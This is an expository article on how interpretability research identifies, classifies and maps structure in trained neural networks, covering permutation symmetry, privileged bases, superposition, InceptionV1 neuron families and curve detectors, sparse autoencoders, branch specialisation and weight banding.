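# How interpretability methods organise and report structure found in trained neural networks

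## Units, positions and functions in a trained network

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word, through a long series of simple arithmetic operations arranged in layers. Training sets the numbers that determine each operation, called weights, and no programmer decides what the parts of the network are for. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out what they do after training. Much of this work is classification, in which researchers pick out parts of a trained network, sort them into types, assign them functions and draw maps of them.

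Much of the vocabulary of interpretability comes from neuroscience, where a "region" is a physical place. Neighbouring neurons in the cortex often have related functions. Most parts of an artificial network have no comparable location, so the meaning of "region" or "cluster" depends on which parts a researcher studied and how they measured nearness.

### The parts that get classified

A unit is any part of a network that a method treats as one item. In convolutional networks, a family of image classifiers, the usual unit is the channel, which applies one small filter at every place in the image and produces a grid of responses. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) calls these channels neurons and describes some in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each most strongly at a different orientation.

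Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each one. Every layer reads from this vector, called the residual stream, and adds its result back to it. Each attention layer has several attention heads working in parallel. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes a head's basic action as moving information from one token's stream to another's. For example, a simple head might always attend to the preceding token and copy information about it into the current token's stream.

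MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers sit between the attention layers and process each token separately. An MLP layer computes many weighted sums of the residual stream and passes each sum through a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses "neuron" only for an output of such a function. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) describes a neuron that is active almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma.

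A single entry of the residual stream, usually called a coordinate or dimension, is also a unit. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that dimension 1423 in Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open language model, has an unusually large value on most tokens, whatever the text is about.

Unlike the other structures in this section, features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) are not parts of the original network. An SAE is an auxiliary network that represents a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. For example, one feature might be active almost only on Arabic script.

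### Four meanings of "where"

A unit's position can refer to the image patch or token it responds to, its depth (the number of layers before it), or the branch or head it belongs to. It can also refer to a direction in the layer's activation space. The activations of a layer with n neurons define a point in an n-dimensional space, and any weighted combination of the neurons is a direction in that space.

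| Unit | Position in the input | Depth | Branch or head | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel | a grid of responses over the image | one layer | one branch, where the network has branches | one axis of the layer's space |
| MLP neuron | one value per token | one layer | none in a standard MLP | one axis of the hidden layer; its output weights also define a direction in the residual stream |
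| Attention head | links pairs of tokens | one layer | is itself the group | reads from and writes to whole subspaces |
| Residual-stream coordinate | one value per token | runs through all layers | none | one axis of the stream |
| SAE feature | one value per token, in a language model | the layer whose activations the SAE rewrites | none, as a rule | any direction |

Depth is a real ordering, since layer 5 operates on the output of layer 4. When Gurnee and colleagues matched neurons across copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting weights, the best matches tended to lie at similar depths. Branches are also real, since InceptionV1's designers split its layers into parallel paths with filters of different sizes, and a channel's path determines what input it can receive. The angles between directions give a usable notion of distance.

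A channel's responses form a map. If the channel detects curves, activity in the top left of the map means there is a curve in the top left of the picture. The channels themselves have no positions relative to one another, so channel 12 is no closer to channel 13 than to channel 300.

### Why the order of neurons carries no information

This can be shown exactly for an MLP layer. Write the layer as

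$$y = W_{out}\,\sigma(W_{in}x + b)$$

where row j of $W_{in}$ holds the incoming weights of neuron j, column j of $W_{out}$ holds its outgoing weights, b is a list of constants and σ is the nonlinear function. Let P be a matrix that reorders a list. Because σ treats every entry separately and in the same way, reordering before it and reordering after it come to the same thing: $\sigma(Pz) = P\sigma(z)$. Now reorder the rows of $W_{in}$ and the entries of b, and undo the reordering in the columns of $W_{out}$:

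$$W_{out}P^{-1}\sigma(PW_{in}x + Pb) = W_{out}P^{-1}P\,\sigma(W_{in}x + b) = y$$

The output is the same for every possible input. This is permutation symmetry.

For example, a network might have two hidden ReLU neurons with incoming weights (1,0) and (0,1), outgoing weights 2 and 3, and no biases. The input (4,5) gives hidden activations of 4 and 5 and an output of 2·4 + 3·5 = 23. Swapping the neurons changes the incoming weights to (0,1) and (1,0), the outgoing weights to 3 and 2, and the hidden activations to 5 and 4, but the output is still 3·5 + 2·4 = 23.

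The n neurons in a layer can be arranged in n! orders without changing what the network computes, provided their weights move with them. Here n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Ten neurons have 3,628,800 possible orders. GPT-2 medium has 4,096 neurons in each MLP layer, and the number of possible orders has about 13,000 digits. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, credit this observation to Hecht-Nielsen in 1990 and show that the heads of an attention layer can also be reordered. *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) describes the same symmetry for the channels of a convolutional network. If similar neurons happened to sit at indices 200 to 220, a reordered copy of the network could have them scattered across the layer and work equally well. The distance between two indices therefore gives no information about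 what the neurons do, unless designers give units fixed positions and train neighbours to respond alike, as in topographic models.

Clusters have to be based on something that doesn't change when neurons are reordered, such as which neurons are active together. This is safer than using the index, but activations can also change while the network's function stays the same. In a ReLU network, one can multiply a neuron's incoming weights by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten. Doing this to the first neuron in the example changes the hidden activations to 40 and 5, but the output is still 0.2·40 + 3·5 = 23. Replacing a neuron with two copies, each with half the outgoing weight, also leaves the output unchanged. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) compared networks with one hidden layer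 by how similarly each responds to pairs of inputs. Rescaling or duplicating neurons changes these similarities, although reordering them does not, and two networks that computed exactly the same function could have nearly uncorrelated patterns of similarity.

The number of neurons of a given type, and how tightly they group, can be partly an accident of how training implemented the function. Theiss and colleagues find that, in some cases, choosing an equivalent network with the smallest weights can determine the pattern. Many training recipes penalise large weights, which favours such networks but doesn't guarantee that training will produce one.

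### Neurons and directions

In a purely linear network, the neurons themselves are arbitrary, as well as their order, and any other set of directions would work equally well. Ferrando and colleagues explain that rotating the hidden activations and building the reverse rotation into the next weight matrix leaves the output unchanged.

A nonlinearity that acts on each neuron separately, such as ReLU, generally gives a different result if the activations are rotated before it and rotated back afterwards. For example, ReLU turns the activations (1, −1) into (1, 0). If they are first rotated by 45 degrees, they become (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. Neurons can therefore be reordered, but in general they can't be mixed together without changing the network's function. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a set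 of axes that the architecture singles out like this a privileged basis. A privileged basis gives researchers a reason to study neurons individually, but it doesn't guarantee that individual neurons will be easy to interpret.

No elementwise nonlinearity acts directly on the residual stream, and layers read from and write to it only through weight matrices. One can therefore rotate the whole stream and adjust every matrix that touches it without changing the network's output. In theory, this makes the stream's basis unprivileged, so any single dimension should be no more interesting than a random direction.

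In practice, some coordinates do stand out. Tim Dettmers had reported values up to 20 times larger than those of any other coordinate, and Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model of 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates took extreme values. They first suspected normalisation, which rescales the stream before each layer reads it, because the standard version depends slightly on the choice of axes. But the outliers remained when they trained a model with a version that treats all directions alike. Rotating that model at random after training barely changed its loss, so the function it had learned did not depend on the axes. However, when they trained models with a random rotation between the stream and the layers, the outliers disappeared from the stream and performance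 was as good as before.

The remaining possible cause was Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales the update of each weight separately and so treats the stored axes as special. Elhage and colleagues only tentatively identified it as the cause. A later post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested this directly on a very small language model of 12 million parameters and found no privileged basis when the model was trained with plain gradient descent.

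Researchers also disagree about whether the large values serve a function. *S2D* (2026) describes them as preventable by-products of the optimiser. Qiu and colleagues argue that they set the scale for the other values. The common form of normalisation divides the whole vector by its overall size, so one huge coordinate shrinks all the others. In their 2-billion-parameter models, replacing this normalisation with a function that handles each coordinate separately cut the peak activation from about 6,000 to 73 but raised the loss by 0.259. Capping activations at 100 in the standard model made training diverge.

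These results can be reconciled. A large component somewhere in the stream may be useful for rescaling, while the optimiser determines that it lands on one axis instead of spreading over many. Two findings fit this reading. When Qiu and colleagues added an explicit gate to do the rescaling, the peaks shrank and the loss fell slightly. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), models with a separate, protected channel for their answer rebuilt the outlier inside that channel. A coordinate can also have a specific function. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traced the emergence of the most extreme values to a single coordinate, fixed for each model, at the input of one MLP layer.

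### Units with several meanings

Even a privileged axis can be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. Neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues found that no subtle shared shape explained this, because images optimised to excite the neuron contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. Polysemantic neurons also make weights harder to interpret, since a single weight connecting two neurons with five meanings each could represent 25 different relations.

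Superposition is the leading explanation for why many neurons respond to several unrelated features. A layer can represent more features than it has neurons if it gives them directions that are almost at right angles, and the resulting interference does little harm when few features are present at once. Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated this in tiny networks that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were often present, the network represented only the two most important, but as they became rarer, it began to represent more. Superposition also occurs in InceptionV1, where one layer has a clean car detector and the next spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. In large language models, neurons with a single clear meaning seem to be rare, which is why many researchers have moved from studying neurons to studying SAE features.

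It is also uncertain whether individual attention heads are the right units to analyse. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* describes transformers trained on artificial sequences in which several independent processes run side by side, so the correct computation is known in advance. Some heads specialised in one process, but in other cases several heads shared a process or one head handled more than one. This may be why some heads look uninterpretable when examined individually.

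### Three grounds for putting a unit in a class

Researchers classify a unit by the inputs that activate it, by what its weights connect to, or by what changes when they intervene on it. The last two concern its functional role, meaning its effect on later computation.

A neuron's activations and its outgoing weights can suggest different functions. Gurnee and colleagues describe neurons in GPT-2 whose outgoing weights lower the probability of a particular set of next tokens, such as years. These neurons are far more active when the next token is in the set. Someone who looked only at activations would label such a neuron "years" and might assume it helps predict them.

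Interference usually means ablation, which means replacing a unit's activation with zero, with its average or with its value on another input. The choice of replacement affects how important the unit appears. In the two-neuron example, setting the first neuron to zero lowers the output from 23 to 15. If the neuron's average over many inputs is 3, replacing its activation with that average lowers the output only to 21, so the neuron looks four times as important when it is set to zero. Redundancy can instead make a unit look less important, since a second unit that carries the same information can hide the loss of the first. Gurnee and colleagues raise this problem for their comma neuron and others like it, because information about the previous token can travel through a transformer by several routes.

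An ablation can also show that a network depends on a unit without showing that the unit represents anything. The clearest case is the outlying coordinates of the residual stream, which stay large across unrelated texts and so seem to carry little information about the input. The learned normalisation weights that multiply them can be tiny, such as 0.006 against an average of about 1, so they contribute almost nothing directly to later layers. Yet capping them damages the model, because the scale of every other coordinate depends on them.

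## Neuron families in the early layers of InceptionV1

In 2020, Chris Olah and other researchers at OpenAI tried to classify all 1,056 neurons in the first five layers of InceptionV1, a 2014 network trained to sort ImageNet photographs into categories. They did this as part of a project called Circuits.

Olah and colleagues sorted the neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1 into families. They define a family as a set of features in one layer that detect small variations of the same thing, such as an edge at different angles. Neurons 70, 110, 112 and 136 of the layer mixed3a belong to one family and differ in the angle at which each responds most strongly, so a circle is the natural arrangement for such a family.

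### From edges to fur

| Layer | Neurons | Filter size | Typical families |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | 64 | 7×7 | Gabor filters, colour contrast |
| conv2d1 | 64 | 1×1 | complex Gabors, colour contrast |
| conv2d2 | 192 | 3×3 | lines, tiny curves, corners, textures |
| mixed3a | 256 | several, in parallel | high-low frequency, curves, small circles and eyes, black and white |
| mixed3b | 480 | several, in parallel | object boundaries, larger curves, spirals, fur, crude heads |

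A Gabor filter responds to an edge between light and dark at one orientation and position. These filters usually come in pairs, one the negative of the other, so if one responds to an edge with its light side on the left, the other responds when the light side is on the right. A complex Gabor in the next layer adds the two and responds to the edge whichever side is light. Colour-contrast detectors respond where one colour meets a nearly complementary one, such as blue and yellow.

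Simple shapes appear in conv2d2. About a quarter of its units respond more to a single long line than to a patch of stripes, and others combine short edges to detect tiny curves or corners. In mixed3a, 15 neurons respond to fine texture on one side and a smooth or blurred area on the other, as when a sharp object stands in front of an out-of-focus background. The researchers called them high-low frequency detectors and had not expected to find them. Boundary detectors in mixed3b combine this cue with edges and changes of colour. The same layer has neurons that detect partings in fur, like the parting in hair on a head, probably because ImageNet contains many dogs.

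### The evidence for each neuron

The researchers began with feature visualisation, which starts from an image of random noise and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to increase one neuron's activation. The features in the final image are there because they made the neuron more active, so the method shows a cause and not only a correlation. However, it mostly shows what produces an extreme response, and the neuron could respond moderately to something else.

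Dataset examples, which are real photographs that activate the neuron, help to check this. They can mislead in a different way, because a photograph contains many things. Many of the images that most strongly activate one curve detector in mixed3b are of clocks, and someone who saw only those photographs might call it a clock detector. The weights are a further check, since incoming weights show which earlier neurons a neuron responds to and outgoing weights show which later neurons it affects. The published survey let readers open any neuron and see the 50 neurons most strongly connected to it in the layers before and after, so they didn't have to rely on examples the researchers had picked.

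The survey used each neuron's feature visualisation as its name, since hundreds of index numbers are hard to remember. The researchers compared the picture to a variable name, which helps a reader follow code without describing everything the variable does. They also published the classification in JSON, a plain-text format that other programs can read, with one file per layer.

### Reading a circuit from the weights

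A circuit is a set of neurons and the weights between them. One of the simplest circuits in the survey is for a mixed3a neuron that responds to areas without colour. Almost all its large weights are negative and come from colour detectors, so it computes roughly NOT(colour 1 OR colour 2 OR colour 3 …). Suppose such a neuron has a constant term of 1 and a weight of −2 from each of three colour detectors. On a grey patch, all three detectors output 0, so the sum is 1 and the neuron is active. If one of them outputs 0.6 instead, the sum is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, which ReLU turns into 0.

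The weights can also show where in the image a neuron needs each ingredient, but only if the filter covers more than one position. For a 3×3 convolution, the input to neuron k at image position (x, y) is

$$z_k(x,y) = b_k + \sum_j \sum_{u=-1}^{1}\sum_{v=-1}^{1} w_{kj}(u,v)\,a_j(x+u,\,y+v)$$

where $a_j$ is the response map of channel j in the previous layer and $b_k$ is a constant. Each pair of channels has nine weights, one for each relative position, and one can draw them as a small grid. In a 1×1 convolution such as conv2d1, u and v can only be 0. That leaves a single number per pair of channels, which shows that a complex Gabor uses a certain edge filter but nothing about the arrangement of edges around it.

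Suppose the grid of weights connecting a fine-texture channel to a high-low frequency detector has the rows (1, 0, −1), (2, 0, −2) and (1, 0, −1). If fine texture appears only in the left column, the channel contributes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. If the texture covers all nine positions, the positive and negative weights cancel and the channel contributes 0. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) reports grids much like this one for neuron 110, which has positive weights on the left from some channels of conv2d2 and positive weights on the right from others.

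The channels fall into the same two groups for every detector in the family. One group responds to fine textures and the other to coarse ones, largely regardless of orientation. The detectors therefore get their orientation from how they arrange these two ingredients, which is good evidence that they form a family in the network and not just in the eyes of the people sorting them. (The grids are slightly idealised. In these branches a 1×1 convolution comes before the 3×3 one, and the researchers multiplied the two sets of weights together, ignoring the ReLU between them.)

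Outgoing weights support the same classification. Of the 20 neurons in mixed3b with the largest weights from this family, eight help to detect boundaries and respond in much the same way whichever side has the fine texture. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* also describes similar families in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50, all between 29% and 33% of the way through each network.

Some neurons in mouse visual cortex may be a biological parallel. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict the responses of neurons in mice, used it to generate images that should activate them, and showed those images to the mice. Many neurons had a receptive field in two parts. One part responded to a texture even when it shifted, while the other responded only to one fixed pattern. The texture was usually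 the finer of the two patterns. In images that strongly activated a neuron, the boundary between the parts tended to follow an object's edge. The match isn't exact, because InceptionV1's detectors don't seem to need one fixed pattern on the coarse side.

### Doubts about the families, and an automatic alternative

The Circuits researchers called their neuron families ad hoc. They suspected some were real, but said many were categories of convenience or ones in which they had little confidence. They studied some neurons for months and others for a few minutes. Many units in mixed3b fitted no family. Some seemed to be on the way to detecting an animal's body part but still responded to many other things. The researchers compared their work to Mendeleev's sorting of the chemical elements, which was useful before anyone could explain it, and left open whether their own families reflected real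 clusters or were only helpful to people.

Network Dissection, a method from MIT CSAIL, replaces this judgement with a score. It compares the area of an image where a unit is active with areas that people have labelled, and divides the overlap by the total area the two cover, a ratio called intersection over union (IoU). A unit gets the label with the highest score if that score passes a threshold, usually 0.04. Two areas of equal size reach 0.04 if they share only about 8% of their area. In one network, 8 of the 96 first-layer units pass, including one labelled "sky" with a score of 0.07. A first-layer filter covers only a few pixels, so that unit probably responds to a colour or plain surface common in skies.

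The Circuits researchers found similar mismatches in mixed3b. Neuron 372 correlated best with "cat", but it appeared to detect whiskers pointing left. Other neurons that looked like ordinary curve or boundary detectors correlated best with objects that such an early layer was unlikely to recognise. Automatic scoring treats every neuron equally, unlike the 2020 survey, but it only measures correlation with a fixed list of concepts. It also doesn't group neurons into families, so the labels would not show that two neurons detect the same shape at different angles.

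### Curve detectors as a test case

Of the families in the survey, the curve detectors seem the most likely to be real. The researchers focused on ten of them in mixed3b and spent months on a study they had expected to take a week.

Feature visualisation always produced curves, even when the researchers added a term that rewarded variety. When they rotated photographs that activated one curve detector, its activation fell and the detector for the next angle became more active. Drawings of simple curves activated the detectors by up to 24 standard deviations more than the average image, while sharp corners had a weaker effect. One weakness was that barely visible changes in a drawing's angle or curvature could alter the response by several standard deviations.

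Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers, also labelled more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly they activated neuron 379. The neuron is active at only about 11% of positions, and usually weakly. Strong activations nearly always came from curves, but they are too rare to have much effect on a simple count. When the researchers weighted each image by its activation, clear and imperfect curves together made up 55% of the total. This is less impressive than the other figures, but the true share is probably higher. Cammarata had begun to see afterimages of curves while labelling, and a later analysis found faint curves in some images he had marked as having none.

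A 5×5 grid of weights connects each detector to each simpler curve detector in mixed3a. If the two detectors have similar orientations, the positive weights in the grid form a curve, so the later detector responds when short pieces of curve line up along a longer one. Earlier detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same path. The whole pattern of weights rotates with the later detector's preferred angle.

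In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues tested this explanation by building a small network and setting its weights by hand. Its neurons responded to drawn curves much as the originals did across a range of radii and angles. The proposed method is therefore enough to produce the behaviour, but the original neurons may also do other things, and Olah and colleagues note that they don't understand the role of many smaller weights. They also found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, but described this evidence as anecdotal.

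### The missing curve detectors

Few of the ten curve detectors responded to curves at certain angles. Some "double curve" neurons, which respond to two very different angles, partly covered these gaps. Superposition was an obvious possible explanation, and sparse autoencoders later provided a way to test this.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on the same five layers, with two to eight times as many features as neurons. Some of the new features matched known curve detectors, and others responded at the missing angles. Double-curve neuron 359 split mainly into two single-curve features and one remaining double-curve feature. When Gorton trained further SAEs with a stronger penalty on activity, the double-curve feature weakened and the single-curve features strengthened, which suggests that the double-curve feature was partly an SAE error.

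The SAE also helped explain units that had been hard to classify. Neuron 44 of conv2d1, which did not fit any family in the 2020 survey, split into features for brightness gradients at several angles, colour contrast and complex Gabors. A boundary detector in mixed3b that responded more strongly to fur on one side split into a general boundary feature and one specific to fur. Some of the neurons left unclassified in the survey were therefore mixtures of features from ordinary families. It is unclear how many, because Gorton presents selected examples rather than a new count of the whole network.

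*Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024) describes a way to find families without sorting features by eye. A group crosscoder is a variant of an SAE that learns to predict the activations for transformed copies of an image, such as rotated ones, from the activations for the original. Features that turn into one another under rotation fall into the same family. In mixed3b, curve features matched themselves only after a 360-degree rotation, while a line feature matched itself after 180 degrees, as expected from their shapes.

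The later layers are less well covered. In layers mixed4a to mixed4e, Bozoukov (2025), *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, found features for animals facing left or right, animal body parts and particular dog breeds, but did not attempt a full taxonomy.

### One curve feature or many?

An SAE can always fill a gap between two curve detectors with another feature, so it is unclear how many curve features there are. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue in *Structuring Sparsity* that there is only one, and that both the neurons and the SAE features are slices of it.

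Their argument depends on how an SAE describes a circle. Suppose the activations for curves at every angle lie on a circle in a plane. Two coordinates are enough to describe any point on it, but SAE features usually can't be negative, and the SAE has to use as few of them as possible at a time. So it can learn many directions around the circle, each covering a narrow range of angles. The number of features then depends more on the SAE than on the network.

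Fel and colleagues instead train a method that groups directions into blocks. Each block is active or inactive as a whole, and an active block can take any value within its directions. On artificial data made by adding circles, spheres and other known shapes, the blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variation in each shape, against about 53% for a standard SAE. This test favours the blocks because the data have exactly the structure the method assumes. In InceptionV1, however, a single block also stayed active for curves at every angle.

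To see how the block represents the angle θ, they drew curves at all orientations and split the block's contribution m(θ) into waves. Apart from a constant,

$$m(\theta)=\sum_{\omega}\left(a_\omega\cos\omega\theta+b_\omega\sin\omega\theta\right)$$

where $a_\omega$ and $b_\omega$ are fixed vectors and ω is the number of times a wave repeats in a full turn. The waves with ω = 1, 2 and 3 account for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The ω = 2 wave is the same for θ and θ + 180°, so a neuron that reads only this wave can't distinguish a curve from the same curve turned upside down. Fel and colleagues use this to explain an observation from 2020, that some families of curve neurons repeat after half a turn. Enough waves can fit any pattern, so they also compared the result with a random baseline and found that it was far from random.

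On this account, the ten neurons sample a circle coarsely, and the detectors that Gorton found sample the same circle more finely. At least for curves, this makes the 2020 grouping into families look better justified than the division into individual neurons. The individual neurons still matter for tracing a circuit, because each has its own ReLU and its own weights to the next layer.

### Sparse autoencoders on newer vision models

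Researchers have since applied SAEs to much larger and more varied models than InceptionV1. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) reports interpretable features in the image encoder DINOv2, the image generator Stable Diffusion, and LLaVA, which answers questions about pictures. It also offers preliminary evidence that visual features persist through the early layers of the language model that receives them.

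Families with an internal geometry seem to exist in newer models too. In the image encoder DINOv3, Fel and colleagues found that the average block used about three dimensions even when allowed 16. One block followed the lighting of a scene, and its strength rose and fell with the measured brightness as a simulated sun moved around rendered objects.

It is harder to say how interpretable these features are in general. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of SAE on DINOv2, on a standard vision transformer and on SigLIP, an image encoder trained together with text. They divided each image into a 4×4 grid and used one model to caption every square. They then gave a language model the captions and a feature's activations on five images, and used it to guess what the feature detects and to predict its activations on ten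 other images. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

The SAEs reproduced 89% to 99% of the variance in the original activations, but their average scores ranged only from 0.02 to 0.43. The scores did not correlate strongly with the usual measures of SAE quality, such as how few features are active at once. A user study gave the method some support, with a correlation of 0.62 between the language model's scores and people's, but it used only 14 images and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87.

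A feature with a low score may still have a clear meaning. Chiaburu and colleagues point out that captions lose visual detail and that most of the resulting explanations used generic words. This would be a particular problem for families like those in InceptionV1, whose members differ only slightly in angle, which a caption is unlikely to mention.

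## Branches, weight bands and modules in vision networks

The neuron families in InceptionV1 are small, and the Circuits researchers also looked for larger structures that might deserve a name like "brain region". Their best candidate was the branch, a sequence of layers that cannot access what parallel layers compute until the branches' outputs come together later in the network.

AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, has two branches because its designers wanted to train it efficiently on two graphics processors. The branches exchange no information until after the second layer. Although the design did not assign colour to either branch, training produced Gabor filters for black-and-white edges in the first layer of one and detectors for broad areas of colour in the first layer of the other.

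Voss and colleagues (2021) report in *Branch Specialization* that this split reappears when AlexNet is retrained, when other architectures have their first layers divided in two, and when the training photographs come from Places, a dataset of scenes, instead of ImageNet. They knew of no other published example, but *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition* (2022) lists several earlier examples in other architectures and tasks.

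Voss and colleagues suggest that a feedback loop causes the split. If one branch happens to start with slightly more colour detectors, its second half can build features from colour more easily than from edges, because it receives only what the first half produces. Once it does, training favours colour detectors in the first half, because the second half can use them. A small early imbalance can therefore grow until the branch contains little besides colour detectors. This explanation is an intuition that they did not test directly.

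### Could the groups in InceptionV1 be chance?

InceptionV1 has nine blocks with four branches each. In layer mixed3a, the branch with 5×5 filters holds 32 of the 256 neurons, including all nine that distinguish black and white from colour. In mixed3b, the 5×5 branch holds 96 of the 480 neurons, including all 30 curve-related ones, such as detectors for circles, spirals and S-shapes.

If the nine black-and-white detectors had landed in mixed3a at random, each would have had a 32/256 = 1/8 chance of being in this branch. The chance for all nine would be (1/8)⁹, or about 7.5 in a billion. This is slightly too high, because two detectors can't take the same place. Once the first is in the branch, only 31 of the remaining 255 places are there, and so on:

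$$\frac{32}{256}\times\frac{31}{255}\times\cdots\times\frac{24}{248}\approx 2.5\times 10^{-9}$$

That is about 2.5 in a billion. For the curve-related neurons, even the simpler calculation gives (1/5)³⁰, or about 1 in 10²¹.

However, Voss and colleagues picked these branches after seeing what was in them, and a network with many branches and families offers many chances to find a coincidence. This probably doesn't matter much here, since even if they could have noticed any of 1,000 combinations of branch and family, the chance of finding a coincidence this extreme would be at most 2.5 in a million.

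Filter (kernel) size is a more serious problem. The other branches use 3×3 or 1×1 filters, and some features may be easier to detect with a larger one. In that case, filter size rather than the separation into branches would explain why the neurons are not placed at random, and no calculation of this kind can rule that out.

Voss and colleagues reply that filter size alone does not explain which features form in which branch. Mixed3a and mixed3b are adjacent layers with fairly similar features at the same scale, so if it did, their 5×5 branches should contain the same features. But the one in mixed3a has no curves and the one in mixed3b has no colour detectors. This is a good argument, though filter size may still contribute, because the curve detectors in mixed3b line up short pieces of curve across a 5×5 grid, which would be harder on a smaller one. AlexNet is cleaner evidence, because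 its two halves use filters of the same size.

Specialisation is not always this clear. AlexNet's later layers are also branched, but Voss and colleagues saw only dozens of small clusters in them and could not be confident that these were more than patterns in noise. Specialisation is easiest to see when a branch makes up a small part of its layer. They also saw it in very deep residual networks such as ResNet-152, where each block adds its output to a running sum and so can act as a parallel branch. Distill, the online journal that published the Circuits articles, described them as early-stage exploratory research.

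Voss and colleagues had no full classification of mixed4a, but they thought its 5×5 branch specialised in complex shapes and three-dimensional geometry. The SAE features that Bozoukov found there support this. The 5×5 branch of mixed4c seems to specialise in the features for left- and right-facing animals. An SAE feature can draw on neurons in several branches, so it belongs to a branch only to some degree. For example, one feature that Bozoukov counts as specialised has about 40% of its norm in a 5×5 branch.

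### The same groups without branches

Branching could create these groups, or it could reveal groups that form anyway. To find out, Voss and colleagues examined networks whose first two convolutional layers have no branches. They took the absolute values of the weights between the two layers and applied a singular value decomposition (SVD), which rewrites a table of numbers as a sum of simple patterns:

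$$|W|=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the strength of pattern i, $u_i$ contains a score for each neuron in the first layer, and $v_i$ contains one for each neuron in the second. Neurons in the first layer with similar scores tend to connect to the same neurons in the second. Taking absolute values makes a strong negative weight count as a strong connection.

For example, suppose two colour detectors each have connections of strength (3, 3, 0, 0) to four neurons in the next layer, and two edge detectors have connections of (0, 0, 2, 2). The strongest pattern has σ = 6 and gives each colour detector a score of 0.71 and each edge detector a score of 0. Reordering the neurons wouldn't change any neuron's score.

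In InceptionV1, the strongest pattern separated colour from black and white, whether the network was trained on ImageNet or Places. The second strongest seemed to follow frequency, meaning how fine or coarse the detail is that a neuron detects. This suggested that a layer with more than two branches would also divide by frequency. Voss and colleagues then trained a small network with four branches in its first layer. One branch specialised in fine black-and-white detail, one in medium and mostly black-and-white detail, one in medium colour detail and one in coarse colour detail.

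Neurons in an ordinary layer can therefore form a group through their connections, even if they are not numbered consecutively and the architecture does not separate them from the rest. It is less clear how distinct such groups are, because even random weights have a strongest pattern, and Voss and colleagues report no comparison with shuffled weights. They also applied the test only to the first two layers, where features are simplest.

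The colour split resembles one in the primate brain, where one type of stripe in visual area V2 contains neurons selective for colour and another contains neurons sensitive to orientation or brightness. In a comment published with the article, the neuroscientists Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes pointed out that the artificial networks specialised without branch-specific rules. By contrast, many neuroscientists would expect each area of the cortex to need its own developmental mechanisms.

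### Weight banding

In the last convolutional layer of many vision models, the weights form horizontal bands. Ludwig Schubert, a Circuits researcher, discovered this by accident and thought it was a bug. *Weight Banding* (Petrov, Voss et al., 2021) investigates when the bands appear.

A neuron in such a layer has a small grid of weights for every channel in the previous layer, which is far too many to inspect one by one. Petrov and colleagues reduced these to three per neuron using non-negative matrix factorisation, which summarises many channels with a few combined ones. They displayed the three as red, green and blue, so each neuron became a small colour picture. In the final layer, nearly all the pictures had horizontal stripes, because the weights differed from top to bottom but hardly at all from left to right.

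Their explanation involves global average pooling, which many vision models apply after the last convolutional layer. It replaces each channel's response map with its average. If a channel detects eyes, the average can show that there is an eye somewhere in the image but not whether it is near the top or the bottom. A filter with horizontal bands can respond to one thing being above another, so some information about vertical position survives the averaging.

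Petrov and colleagues tested this in a simplified network that reliably developed bands. When they rotated all the training images by 90 degrees, the bands became vertical, which shows that the pattern depends on the images and is not a numerical quirk. When they removed the global average pooling, the bands disappeared. The next layer then needed separate weights for each of the 7 × 7 = 49 positions, 49 times as many as before, and the network overfitted its training images. AlexNet, which also lacks global average pooling, has no bands.

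Another experiment fits this explanation less well. Petrov and colleagues averaged each row but kept the rows separate. This preserved vertical position, so the network should have had little need for bands. The bands vanished from the last layer, but clear ones appeared in the layer before it. In full-sized networks, rotating the images affected InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19 as expected, but removing the pooling left the bands in VGG19 largely unchanged. Pooling therefore seems to be an important cause, but probably not the only one.

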